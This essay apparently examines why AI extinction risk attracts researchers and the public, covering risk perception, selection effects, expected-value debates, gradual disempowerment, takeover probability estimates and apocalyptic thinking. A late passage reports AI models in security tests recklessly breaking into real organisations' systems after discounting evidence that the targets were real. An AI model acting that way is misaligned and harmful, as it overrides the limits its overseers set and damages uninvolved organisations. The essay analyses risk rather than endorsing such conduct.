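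Staff at a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, a campaign agency and a think tank ran this test, and they want to mobilise the public. They worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they had a strategy to support, they wrote the messages, and three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. The test also measured willingness to act rather than interest, and someone could be riveted by a documentary about rogue AI but see no point in writing to a senator about it. It took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation, and the themes might rank differently now.

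### Four hazards compared

The table compares these forces across four dangers. The placements are judgements based on the definitions above, not survey ratings.

| Hazard | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Examples people can recall | Likely response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plane crash | High | Low | Many, often on film | Intense interest for a few days |
| Heart disease | Low | Low | Many, but mostly private | Little excitement, steady concern among patients and families |
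| Engineered pandemic | High | High | None on a global scale, though Covid-19 is close | Strong interest, with Covid-19 as the yardstick |
| AI takeover | High for those who find it plausible | Very high | Only fictional ones | Fascination in some people, disbelief in others |

The first two rows show a familiar contrast. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes that people fear things that kill many at once in one place, such as a plane crash, more than heart disease, which kills far more people one at a time. But heart disease has hospital departments, research charities and its own medical specialty, none of which depend on the disease being exciting. Concern seems to last when patients and professionals have a direct stake in the problem, and extinction has no equivalent group of patients.

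An engineered pandemic and an AI takeover look alike on Slovic's two dimensions, and both should alarm people more than almost anything else. They differ in what people can remember. Almost everyone alive has been through a pandemic, whereas the only AI takeovers anyone has seen are in films and novels, whose effects on belief are a separate question. Nor does dread of AI takeover grow much with the number of deaths. A story in which a machine kills one family could easily be more gripping than one in which it kills everybody, and it would certainly be easier to film. (Bostrom's good-story bias, the tendency to find a scenario likelier because it makes a good story, is a further complication.)

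Ordinary psychology can therefore explain why vivid disasters draw a large audience and why people become briefly alarmed about extinction when something brings it into the news, but not why anyone would spend a career studying extinction. If a common taste for disaster determined what scholars study, many more of them would study shipwrecks and serial killers. Critics who want to explain why some researchers work on extinction need to identify a motive that is stronger in those researchers than in other people.

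Schubert and colleagues also put their question to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the version without any reminder about the future and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the general public. The sample is tiny, and the survey can't show whether these people took up the cause because they already held this view or learned the view from others after becoming interested in the subject.

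## What makes an idea interesting to intellectuals

A taste for surprising ideas could draw scholars to the study of human extinction even if they enjoy disasters no more than other people do. In *That's Interesting!*, the sociologist Murray Davis (1971) argued that theories become famous because people find them surprising. He claimed that theorists become great because their theories are interesting, and that it matters very little whether the theories are true. In his view, people soon forget scholars who carefully verify trivial theories.

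### Denying what people half believe

Davis collected well-known social theories and found that he could restate each as "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". A theory that confirms what its audience already thinks seems obvious to them. If it concerns something they have no opinion about, it seems irrelevant, and if it contradicts everything they believe, it seems absurd. An interesting theory denies one particular assumption they hold. The more firmly they hold it, the more interesting they find the denial, until they hold it so firmly that they decide the theorist is mad.

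Davis sorted these denials into twelve forms, each with its opposite. Some well-known claims about extreme risks fit them closely:

| Form of denial | Davis's example | Claim about extreme risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good thing is really bad | Nietzsche on Christian morality | A machine built to help people could kill them |
| A stable thing is really unstable | Marx on bourgeois society | Civilisation could end this century |
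| Separate things are really one | Freud on dreams, jokes and slips of the tongue | Asteroids, pandemics and AI pose a single kind of risk |
| A local thing is really general | Mannheim on ideology, which he found in every class | Morality covers everyone who will ever live, so the largest moral problem lies in the future |
| Related things are really unrelated | Durkheim on suicide and climate | Great intelligence would not make a machine kind |

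The claim about the future is a good example of denying a weakly held assumption. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, a short reminder about humanity's long-term prospects roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. People who change their answer after reading one paragraph can't have held the old one very firmly. The idea of an AI takeover comes closer to sounding mad, which may be why it fascinates some people while others dismiss it.

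Davis writes more confidently than his evidence warrants. He studied theories that were already in wide circulation and did not compare them with forgotten ones, many of which presumably denied common assumptions too. His scheme also has twelve forms and their opposites, so almost any claim will fit one of them. The critics' own charge that people who seem to be worrying about humanity are really enjoying themselves fits, as does the comparison between papers on extinction and papers on dung beetles.

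An interesting claim can also be true. One of Davis's examples is the link between cigarettes and illness, which caught the public's attention because people had assumed the two were unrelated.

The theory is also better at explaining why people notice an idea than why they keep working on it. Davis thought that a claim that surprises one generation becomes a routine assumption for the next and then loses its appeal. Many researchers already knew of warnings about AI by 2019, but most of the growth in AI safety papers came after that, so novelty is unlikely to explain much of it.

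### The rewards of the work

Extreme risks also offer thinkers rewards that last longer than surprise, including a supply of unsolved theoretical puzzles. How can anyone estimate the probability of something that has never happened? How could a programmer give a machine a goal that it can't satisfy in some disastrous way? A philosopher or a programmer can start on such questions without a laboratory.

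A newcomer to existential risk research also has far fewer papers to compete with than a newcomer to malaria research. Davis thought many scientists look for new theories because the accepted ones bore them and because they want to make a name for themselves. Someone who joins a small, growing field early has a better chance of becoming known.

Then there is the importance of the role. A person who works on extinction can believe that their work might matter to everyone alive and to everyone who could live later. That belief might even be correct, if the moral argument from the stakes is sound, but it is gratifying either way. (Status and funding within the AI safety community are further rewards.)

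Distributing bed nets offers little of this. Trials showed decades ago that insecticide-treated nets save children's lives, and a net costs only a few dollars. The remaining difficulty is mostly delivery. Someone has to count the households in each village, get the trucks through before the rains, persuade families to sleep under the nets, and repeat it all about three years later when the nets wear out. This work saves lives, but it doesn't challenge anyone's assumptions or produce material for a philosophy journal.

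The management scholar Eric Tsang wrote *What's Wrong with Writing and Publishing Interesting Academic Articles?* (2021) because he thought management researchers had followed Davis's advice too enthusiastically. He objects that being interesting has little to do with the main aims of science, explaining things and solving problems, and points out that scientists fighting Covid-19 had no time to wonder whether their findings were interesting. This is a fair objection to Davis's account as advice, but it doesn't refute it as a description of how academics behave.

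The contrast with bed nets can mislead, because it compares an unsolved problem with one that has a known solution. Malaria also has unsolved problems, such as mosquitoes that resist insecticide, and thousands of researchers work on them. Preventing extreme catastrophes also involves dull work, such as inspecting laboratories and stockpiling masks. If people choose work for its intellectual interest, we would expect them to crowd into theory and neglect practical work in both fields. Some of that would be sensible anyway, since a good philosopher may be bad at managing logistics.

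### Boring apocalypses

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) accuse researchers on existential risk of something like this preference. They argue that the field concentrates on single dramatic events with a clear path to extinction, and overlooks slower failures that could combine to produce the same result. To describe these failures, they borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

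Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes people likely to succumb to it, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, in this case because the houses stand in an earthquake zone. The multiplication signs show that a modest hazard can do enormous damage to a fragile society, while a robust one might survive something much worse. They aren't meant for calculating with actual numbers.

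Liu and colleagues list vulnerabilities such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops, public distrust of the authorities, and missile forces that rely on fallible warning systems. A crop disease, for example, could do far more harm if farmers everywhere grew the same few varieties. Liu and colleagues also worry that a neat technical fix for one spectacular hazard could give policymakers a false sense of security.

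In a conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (Kuhlemann, 2019), the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann argued that "sexy" risks get more resources and air time than "unsexy" ones. In Nathaniel Cooke's summary, sexy risks arrive suddenly, involve advanced technology and belong to an obvious academic discipline, while unsexy risks build up gradually, come mainly from human behaviour and belong to no particular discipline.

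If Kuhlemann and Liu and colleagues are right, the critics can support their case by comparing catastrophes that are similarly serious but differ in drama. But neither argument includes a count of how much attention each kind of risk receives. In the count by Jehn and colleagues, climate change, which Kuhlemann classes as unsexy, was nearly as large a topic as AI. Her main example of a neglected risk is overpopulation, which was a famous fear in the 1960s and 1970s. People may have lost interest because birth rates fell. Researchers also have a good reason to start with single hazards, since an asteroid is much easier to study than the interaction of food prices, distrust and crop disease.

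The paper's reception fits Davis's account better than it fits a simple love of drama. Liu and colleagues first presented it in 2016 to specialists who were used to thinking about single hazards, and it denied that assumption. The phrase "boring apocalypse" is also the kind of title Davis thought catchy, because it joins two seemingly incompatible things, as "The Lonely Crowd" does. The editors of the 2024 anthology that includes the paper describe its approach as "now widely adopted". They may be generous, since they chose the paper, but other researchers have also taken up the subject, for example in the review article *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, 2025).

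### A slow catastrophe wins attention

Until recently, most discussion of existential risk from AI concerned either people misusing it or a system suddenly seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in one role after another, with no villain and no decisive moment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, around 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore depend on humans as workers and customers, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could live off taxes on AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge would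 lose to faster rivals, and the winners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter, so the process could end in extinction without any AI having planned it.

Gradual disempowerment quickly gained attention, which suggests that researchers don't simply prefer sudden disasters. One of the main machine-learning conferences accepted a version of the paper, *Position* (Kulveit, 2025), within months. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* now lists organisations that work on the risk or at least acknowledge it. Newcomers also had plenty to work on. In May 2025 one of the paper's authors, Raymond D (2025), published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a post that shares the paper's main title. It listed research projects he wanted someone to do, many of which he thought a smart, motivated undergraduate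 could manage.

Davis can explain this reception, because the paper denied specialists' assumption that the danger lay in a sudden takeover. He also observed that a claim that surprises experts can seem obvious to everyone else, and deBoer, an essayist rather than an AI researcher, had already written in 2024 that he feared something similar more than killer robots. But the paper may also have done well because its argument is good, or because AI had begun to do the work of more people. Its success counts against the idea that a catastrophe must be sudden to attract researchers. It doesn't show that they are indifferent to drama, since the permanent defeat of the human species would be dramatic even if it happened slowly.

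In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complicates the test by objecting that such scenarios treat society as a passive onlooker. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's view all make matters worse and none represents people fighting back. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and expects AI to provoke strikes, political movements and perhaps violence. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to change its course, possibly before it arrives.

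Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, and a forecast without resistance is incomplete, but it is less clear whether they would win. He concedes that the direct effects of the Luddites' revolt were short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and they answer that economic power would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. Another critical essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, raises nearly the opposite worry, that society may already be too damaged to recognise the problem and correct it.

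Jedlička objects to one scenario partly because it is too undramatic. He would put back the conflict, the rival camps and the chance of revolution. He supports these changes with historical cases, though a critic might suspect him of preferring a better story. History does contain a lot of conflict, and a forecast can be wrong because it leaves that out.

### Who becomes a specialist

The more convincing people find an idea, the more likely they are to make a career of it. This self-selection can raise specialists' average estimate of a risk even if each of them is honest and careful.

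Suppose 1,000 people look at the same evidence about some catastrophe. Of these, 900 put its probability at 1% and 100 put it at 20%, so the average is 2.9%. Then one in a hundred of the unworried people and one in five of the worried ones decide to study the subject. The new field has 9 unworried members and 20 worried ones, and their average estimate is about 14%. A survey of only the specialists would give a figure nearly five times the average of the whole group, although nobody had learned anything new.

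The public may also hear disproportionately from people who take a risk seriously. Those who think it negligible rarely bother to publish an estimate, and listeners may ignore the ones who do because they have no record of work on the subject. However, researchers who want to seem respectable may give a lower estimate than they believe.

Defenders can reply that if the evidence for a danger is good, people who study it should become more worried than people who don't. Lung specialists probably think worse of smoking than the average person does, and nobody takes this as a sign of bias. Either expertise or bias would produce a gap between specialists and everyone else.

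The existing comparisons are also inconsistent. Coleman and colleagues found that the American public and specialists gave almost the same estimate of the chance of extinction. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, people with strong records of predicting other events gave a median of about 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with 6% for the specialists, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Selection into the field may depend more on people's values than on their probability estimates. Schubert and colleagues found that people committed to reducing existential risk were far more likely than the public to judge extinction uniquely bad, though they questioned only a few such people.

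Better data could separate selection from expertise:

- Researchers could ask people for their estimates before they enter the field and again several years later. High estimates at the start would point to selection, while a later rise would point to learning, or to the influence of colleagues.
- They could pay randomly chosen outsiders to study the subject for several months. If the outsiders moved most of the way towards the specialists' view, selection could explain only a small part of the gap. The reading list would have to include the best sceptics.
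- They could track people who leave. A field that loses its members when they become less worried will look more worried than the evidence warrants.
- They could compare specialists and outsiders on related events that will happen, or fail to happen, within a year or two. Specialists who really know more should predict these better, although skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to extinction.

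Selection should matter least where a risk can be measured well. Someone may take up astronomy because they are terrified of asteroids, but telescopes have found nearly all of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so even a frightened astronomer has to accept the same low estimate as everyone else. Nobody can survey future AI systems this way, so researchers' prior beliefs influence their estimates much more.

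## The case that the stakes justify the attention

Selection and taste are not the only possible reasons for studying extinction. People may also have thought about it and concluded that it deserves the effort. Their argument has four premises:

1. The loss would be immense.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Work can reduce the risk.
4. Few people do that work.

The last premise matters because the first people to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements, so one more researcher does more good in a field of a hundred than in a field of fifty thousand. If all four premises are true, someone with no fascination with disaster would still have a good reason to work on preventing extinction.

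Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Counts of papers and funding broadly support the fourth, though less firmly for AI than they once did. Pierson and Gibert say in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether extinction is likely enough to worry about and whether anyone can reduce the risk.

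### An example with present lives only

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that some catastrophe will kill everyone alive. With 8 billion people at risk, the expected loss is 8 million lives. Now suppose a research programme cuts the risk by one hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%. The programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so this is about as good as preventing every malaria death for seven weeks.

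A donor also needs to know the price. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that 5,000 dollars spent on bed nets can save a life. Saving 80,000 lives with nets would therefore cost 400 million dollars, if the price stayed the same at that scale. The programme is a better buy than nets if it costs less than that, but the answer changes enormously with how well it works:

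| Share of the 0.1% risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 80,000 | $400 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | $4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 | $40,000 |
| None | 0 | $0 |

Work to prevent a catastrophe saves nobody if it has no effect, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Researchers can count the surviving children in a trial of bed nets, but they can't count the extinctions that a safety programme prevented. The work could even make things worse. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, helped invent a way to make AI do what people want by training it on people's ratings of its answers. The method also helped make chatbots a commercial success, which some people in the field think sped up the race to build more powerful systems.

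The figure of 80,000 lives is also an average over two very different outcomes. The programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one, whereas a large distribution of nets will almost certainly save some children. A donor can accept the arithmetic and still prefer the nets for that reason.

The case is much stronger if the probability is higher. The median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%. At that probability, the expected loss is 400 million lives, and reducing the risk by a hundredth would save an expected 4 million, nearly as many as malaria kills in seven years. Thorstad tells Pierson and Gibert that around 2024 some effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, began to argue that people could worry about AI without caring especially about the distant future.

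### Adding future generations

The older argument does depend on the distant future. In 1984, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues later adapted this comparison for their surveys. Parfit correctly expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the 100% war would kill only 80 million more people, but Parfit was thinking of everyone who could descend from the survivors of the 99% war.

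A great many people could live in the future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose argument Pierson and Gibert summarise, note that humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. Bostrom's 2013 paper used a scenario in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to 10^16 lives if each lasts a century. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million. Because of numbers like these, some philosophers adopted longtermism, roughly the view that the most important effects of what we do now are those on the far future.

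One objection is that people who never exist can't miss anything. Some philosophers hold that making people happier is good but creating additional happy people is neutral. On that view, most of Bostrom's 100 million lives don't count. Extinction might still be worse than its death toll suggests, because it would end every culture, science and family and leave people's projects unfinished. Nobody knows how to weigh that serious loss against the benefit of buying bed nets.

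### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He meant the title as a slogan for this principle, and wrote the article in reply to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A cold night had stopped the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets, from working properly. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had foreseen this. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in a memo six months earlier that people could die. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials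 objected, one of them asking whether he was supposed to launch "next April", and the managers changed their minds.

NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

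Price wants a much stricter safety standard for AI than for Challenger, because AI might put 8 billion lives at stake rather than seven. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He also thinks the burden of proof belongs on whoever wants to dismiss the danger. Emergency rooms work this way when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks to avoid missing a real one.

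The principle is sound, but it is harder to apply than the Challenger example suggests. Boisjoly could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it, and NASA could have avoided the danger by waiting for a warmer day. Experts on AI disagree about what would go wrong, and people could die if a long delay held up new medicines. "Big bang, low bar" is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it.

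Another worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that the principle would let anyone demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. In a dialogue by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet.

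Price replies that people can reject most such demands by checking whether anyone with expertise makes them, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answers the objection for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, but not for anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10^-8, since that argument would hold even if the work had almost no chance of making a difference. In either case, one researcher has only a tiny chance of preventing extinction, but airlines need safety inspectors even though each one has only a tiny chance of preventing a plane crash.

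### Does high risk make the work less valuable?

Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions and attacks their mathematics. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, humanity will probably die out soon, so the future is worth only four centuries, compared with almost a thousand if *r* is 0.1%.

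Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth one century plus the future that follows, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If existential risk would otherwise be the same in every century, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, because the survivors face the original risk again in the next century. People who warn that every century is extremely dangerous therefore can't also assume that humanity will last a billion years.

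This is a strong objection to astronomical numbers like Bostrom's, though a century of human life is still a great deal. Eight billion people living for a hundred years is 800 billion years of life. Removing a hundredth of this century's risk would be worth 8 billion of those years, or 100 million lives of 80 years. Thorstad's own example is an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth, which by the same arithmetic gains less than a year of one person's life. Lifting a few people out of poverty could easily do more good. In his model, the case therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise, how much the work can do.

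Defenders can avoid the limit by adopting what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.1%. Surviving this century is then worth a thousand future centuries, so cutting its risk from 20% to 18% gains an expected twenty centuries. In the original model, the same cut gains a tenth of a century. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for the hypothesis.

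But someone can doubt the hypothesis without giving it a probability of zero. If it has a one in ten chance of being true, the cut still gains about two centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, similarly quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans survive a full billion years. The long future might therefore be unlikely without being as improbable as the mugger's promise in Pascal's mugging.

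Thorstad also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending 250 billion dollars to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable model, each extra year of human life costs between 12.5 cents and 5 dollars. Thorstad objects that people saved from a plague could still die out from something else. If the total risk is 20% a century and the spending only helps in this century, the price rises to between 250 and 1,000 dollars, compared with about 100 dollars for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1%, the price is between 13 and 50 dollars, still lower than the charities'. On the less favourable models, the price is far higher than the charities' in either case.

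Thorstad credits effective altruists with being among the few groups that warned of a pandemic before Covid-19, and he thinks preventing the next one is worthwhile even if it could kill "only" 10 million people. But he objects that longtermists need such work to be the best use of money, and without the astronomical numbers, preventing malaria might be better.

### Does dwelling on doom do harm?

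Price assumes that ignoring a real danger is much worse than worrying about an unreal one. Pinker disagrees, arguing that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He says that fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which did not exist, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the invasion of 2003. These examples show that drastic action should require stronger evidence than investigation does. They are a weaker objection to modest precautions, such as when warnings about the ozone layer led governments to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

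Pinker's greatest fear is fatalism. If people think humanity is finished, they may see no point in giving anything up to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, found that about half of all respondents agreed with this statement, so the pessimists were not very unusual. Almost 80% of all respondents also agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future, so many evidently held both views. The survey can't show whether frightening messages cause despair, since gloomy people may be more willing to believe them.

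In a comment in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains deserve suspicion, but the probability that ten independent assumptions are all true, if each is as uncertain as a coin toss, is about 0.1%, the same as in the example with 80,000 lives. For his objection to succeed, the assumptions would have to be much less likely to be true than that, or Pinker would have to argue, as he sometimes does, that such numbers only express somebody's confidence.

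### The dispute over probability in late 2026

The best-known estimates refer to different events. In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He began by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (transcribed in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. A week later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the three-year risk near 50%, assuming that the laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

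Christiano thinks a takeover would probably kill many people, but it might not kill everyone, so multiplying his 10% by 8 billion would overstate the expected deaths. Even if only one takeover in ten led to extinction, his estimate would still imply a 1% chance of extinction in a single year, or 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger, by contrast, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

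Other researchers are less worried. David Dalrymple, who has worked on mathematical guarantees of AI safety, had lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5% by July, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI before 2029, with systems surpassing every human expert, at over 50%, while Ege Erdil says about 20%. They also disagree about how much we can infer from the good behaviour of today's systems about the way far more powerful ones would treat us.

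Pinker is right to call such figures readouts of confidence, since none of them is a measurement. But his objection applies equally to very low estimates. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, points out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk from AI is one in a billion and is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the sceptic has made a mistake. Doubt changes high estimates proportionally much less. If Hubinger has only a 50% chance of being right and the risk is otherwise negligible, 10% becomes 5%.

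Some evidence about how AI systems behave is now available too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their task.

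The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of it with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

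The incidents count against one of Pinker's arguments. He finds it implausible that people clever enough to build a very powerful AI would give it control without testing it, or that such an AI would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In these incidents, people were testing the models when the test went wrong, and models skilled enough to break into companies misjudged whether those companies were real.

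But the incidents fell far short of a takeover. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other AI systems or tried to hide what they had done. It was judging its own products, though it has given METR, an outside research group, access to investigate. The models were asked to hack in these tests, and they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Someone who expects a takeover would predict accidents like these, but so would someone who expects powerful software to be unreliable, so the incidents should not change either person's mind much.

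If the risk is anywhere near 10%, the second premise is secure and the third is the weak one. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving the problem (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Long odds don't make the work pointless, since in the worked example removing one hundredth of a much smaller risk was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Christiano's most immediate proposal, which needs no scientific breakthrough, is that the laboratories stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks securing them would take months, perhaps a year. He admits that few people agree with him.

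## What makes thinking apocalyptic, and whether technologists fit

Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover within three years resembles much older predictions in which a few people announced that the world would soon end and urged everyone else to act. Critics who notice the resemblance often conclude that AI catastrophe appeals to technologists for the same reasons the Last Judgement appealed to earlier believers. Testing that idea requires a definition of apocalyptic thinking narrow enough to exclude some people.

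### Cohn's millenarians

The historian Norman Cohn shaped the modern study of the subject with *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a history of prophets and rebels in northern and central Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Cohn had interrogated SS men in Vienna after the Second World War. He concluded that many of the crimes of totalitarian regimes could not have happened without ideological fanaticism, and looked for its medieval roots.

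The people Cohn studied were millenarians, who expect a perfect age to follow the collapse of the present order. They hoped for a salvation with five features:

- collective, so that the faithful would enjoy it as a group
- terrestrial, on this earth and not in heaven
- imminent, arriving soon and suddenly
- total, making life perfect and not just better
- supernatural, with God or some other power bringing it about

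Cohn found similar hopes in Nazism and Soviet communism, where theories of race or class took the place of God. He also thought the followers of medieval prophets and of modern dictators showed symptoms of paranoid delusion. Some critics objected to this diagnosis, and Cohn later concluded that psychoanalysis couldn't explain social phenomena. People still use his description of what millenarians believed, but the problems with his account of their mental state are a reason to be cautious about diagnosing technologists.

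Later scholars widened the category. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), by the research centre behind the dictionary, lists several types of millenarianism that the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger distinguished. Catastrophic millenarians expect the perfect age only after the present order has collapsed, while progressive ones work towards it by improving society. Avertive millenarians think people can prevent the catastrophe if they respond in the right way.

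CenSAMM's companion entry, *Apocalypticism* (2021), goes further and includes belief in the "possible" destruction of the world. By that standard, an astronomer who gives an asteroid a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth is apocalyptic, and so is nearly everyone who has thought about nuclear weapons. A definition this wide can't help explain why some people find the end of the world more absorbing than others. In the narrower sense, apocalyptic thinking is the belief that the present order will soon end in a total transformation that gives history its meaning.

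### Three marks and four errors

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, offers a stricter test in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He finds three main features in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in there.

Jews and Christians under Greek or Roman rule, who saw evil winning all around them, wrote the ancient apocalyptic texts. Even so, Geraci's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book, describes apocalyptic believers as fundamentally optimistic, because they expected their troubles to end in redemption. He would call most Hollywood disaster films "eschatological", meaning they deal with the end of the world but not with the new one that is supposed to follow.

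The sociologist James Hughes is more interested in how such habits of mind affect people's judgement of real dangers. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he describes four errors. Utopians are too sure things will turn out well, and apocalyptic pessimists are too sure they won't. Fatalists believe nothing people do can change the outcome. Messianists believe a particular person, group or project has a unique role in securing the outcome. Hughes says people who make any of these errors tend to undervalue ordinary politics and often divide the world into friends and enemies.

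Hughes adds that a judgement can look like one of these errors and still be correct. Dread was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. Hughes has led organisations that promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. He therefore had some reason to be lenient towards transhumanists, but he applies his list of errors to them as well.

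### Four cases

The table applies Geraci's marks to four groups of technologists. The answers are judgements, and the third row in particular is open to dispute.

| Case | Alienation from the present | Heavenly new world | Transformed bodies | Apocalyptic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Yes, mostly from the human body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Little | Not as a result of the catastrophe | No | In part, because of Yudkowsky's earlier hopes |
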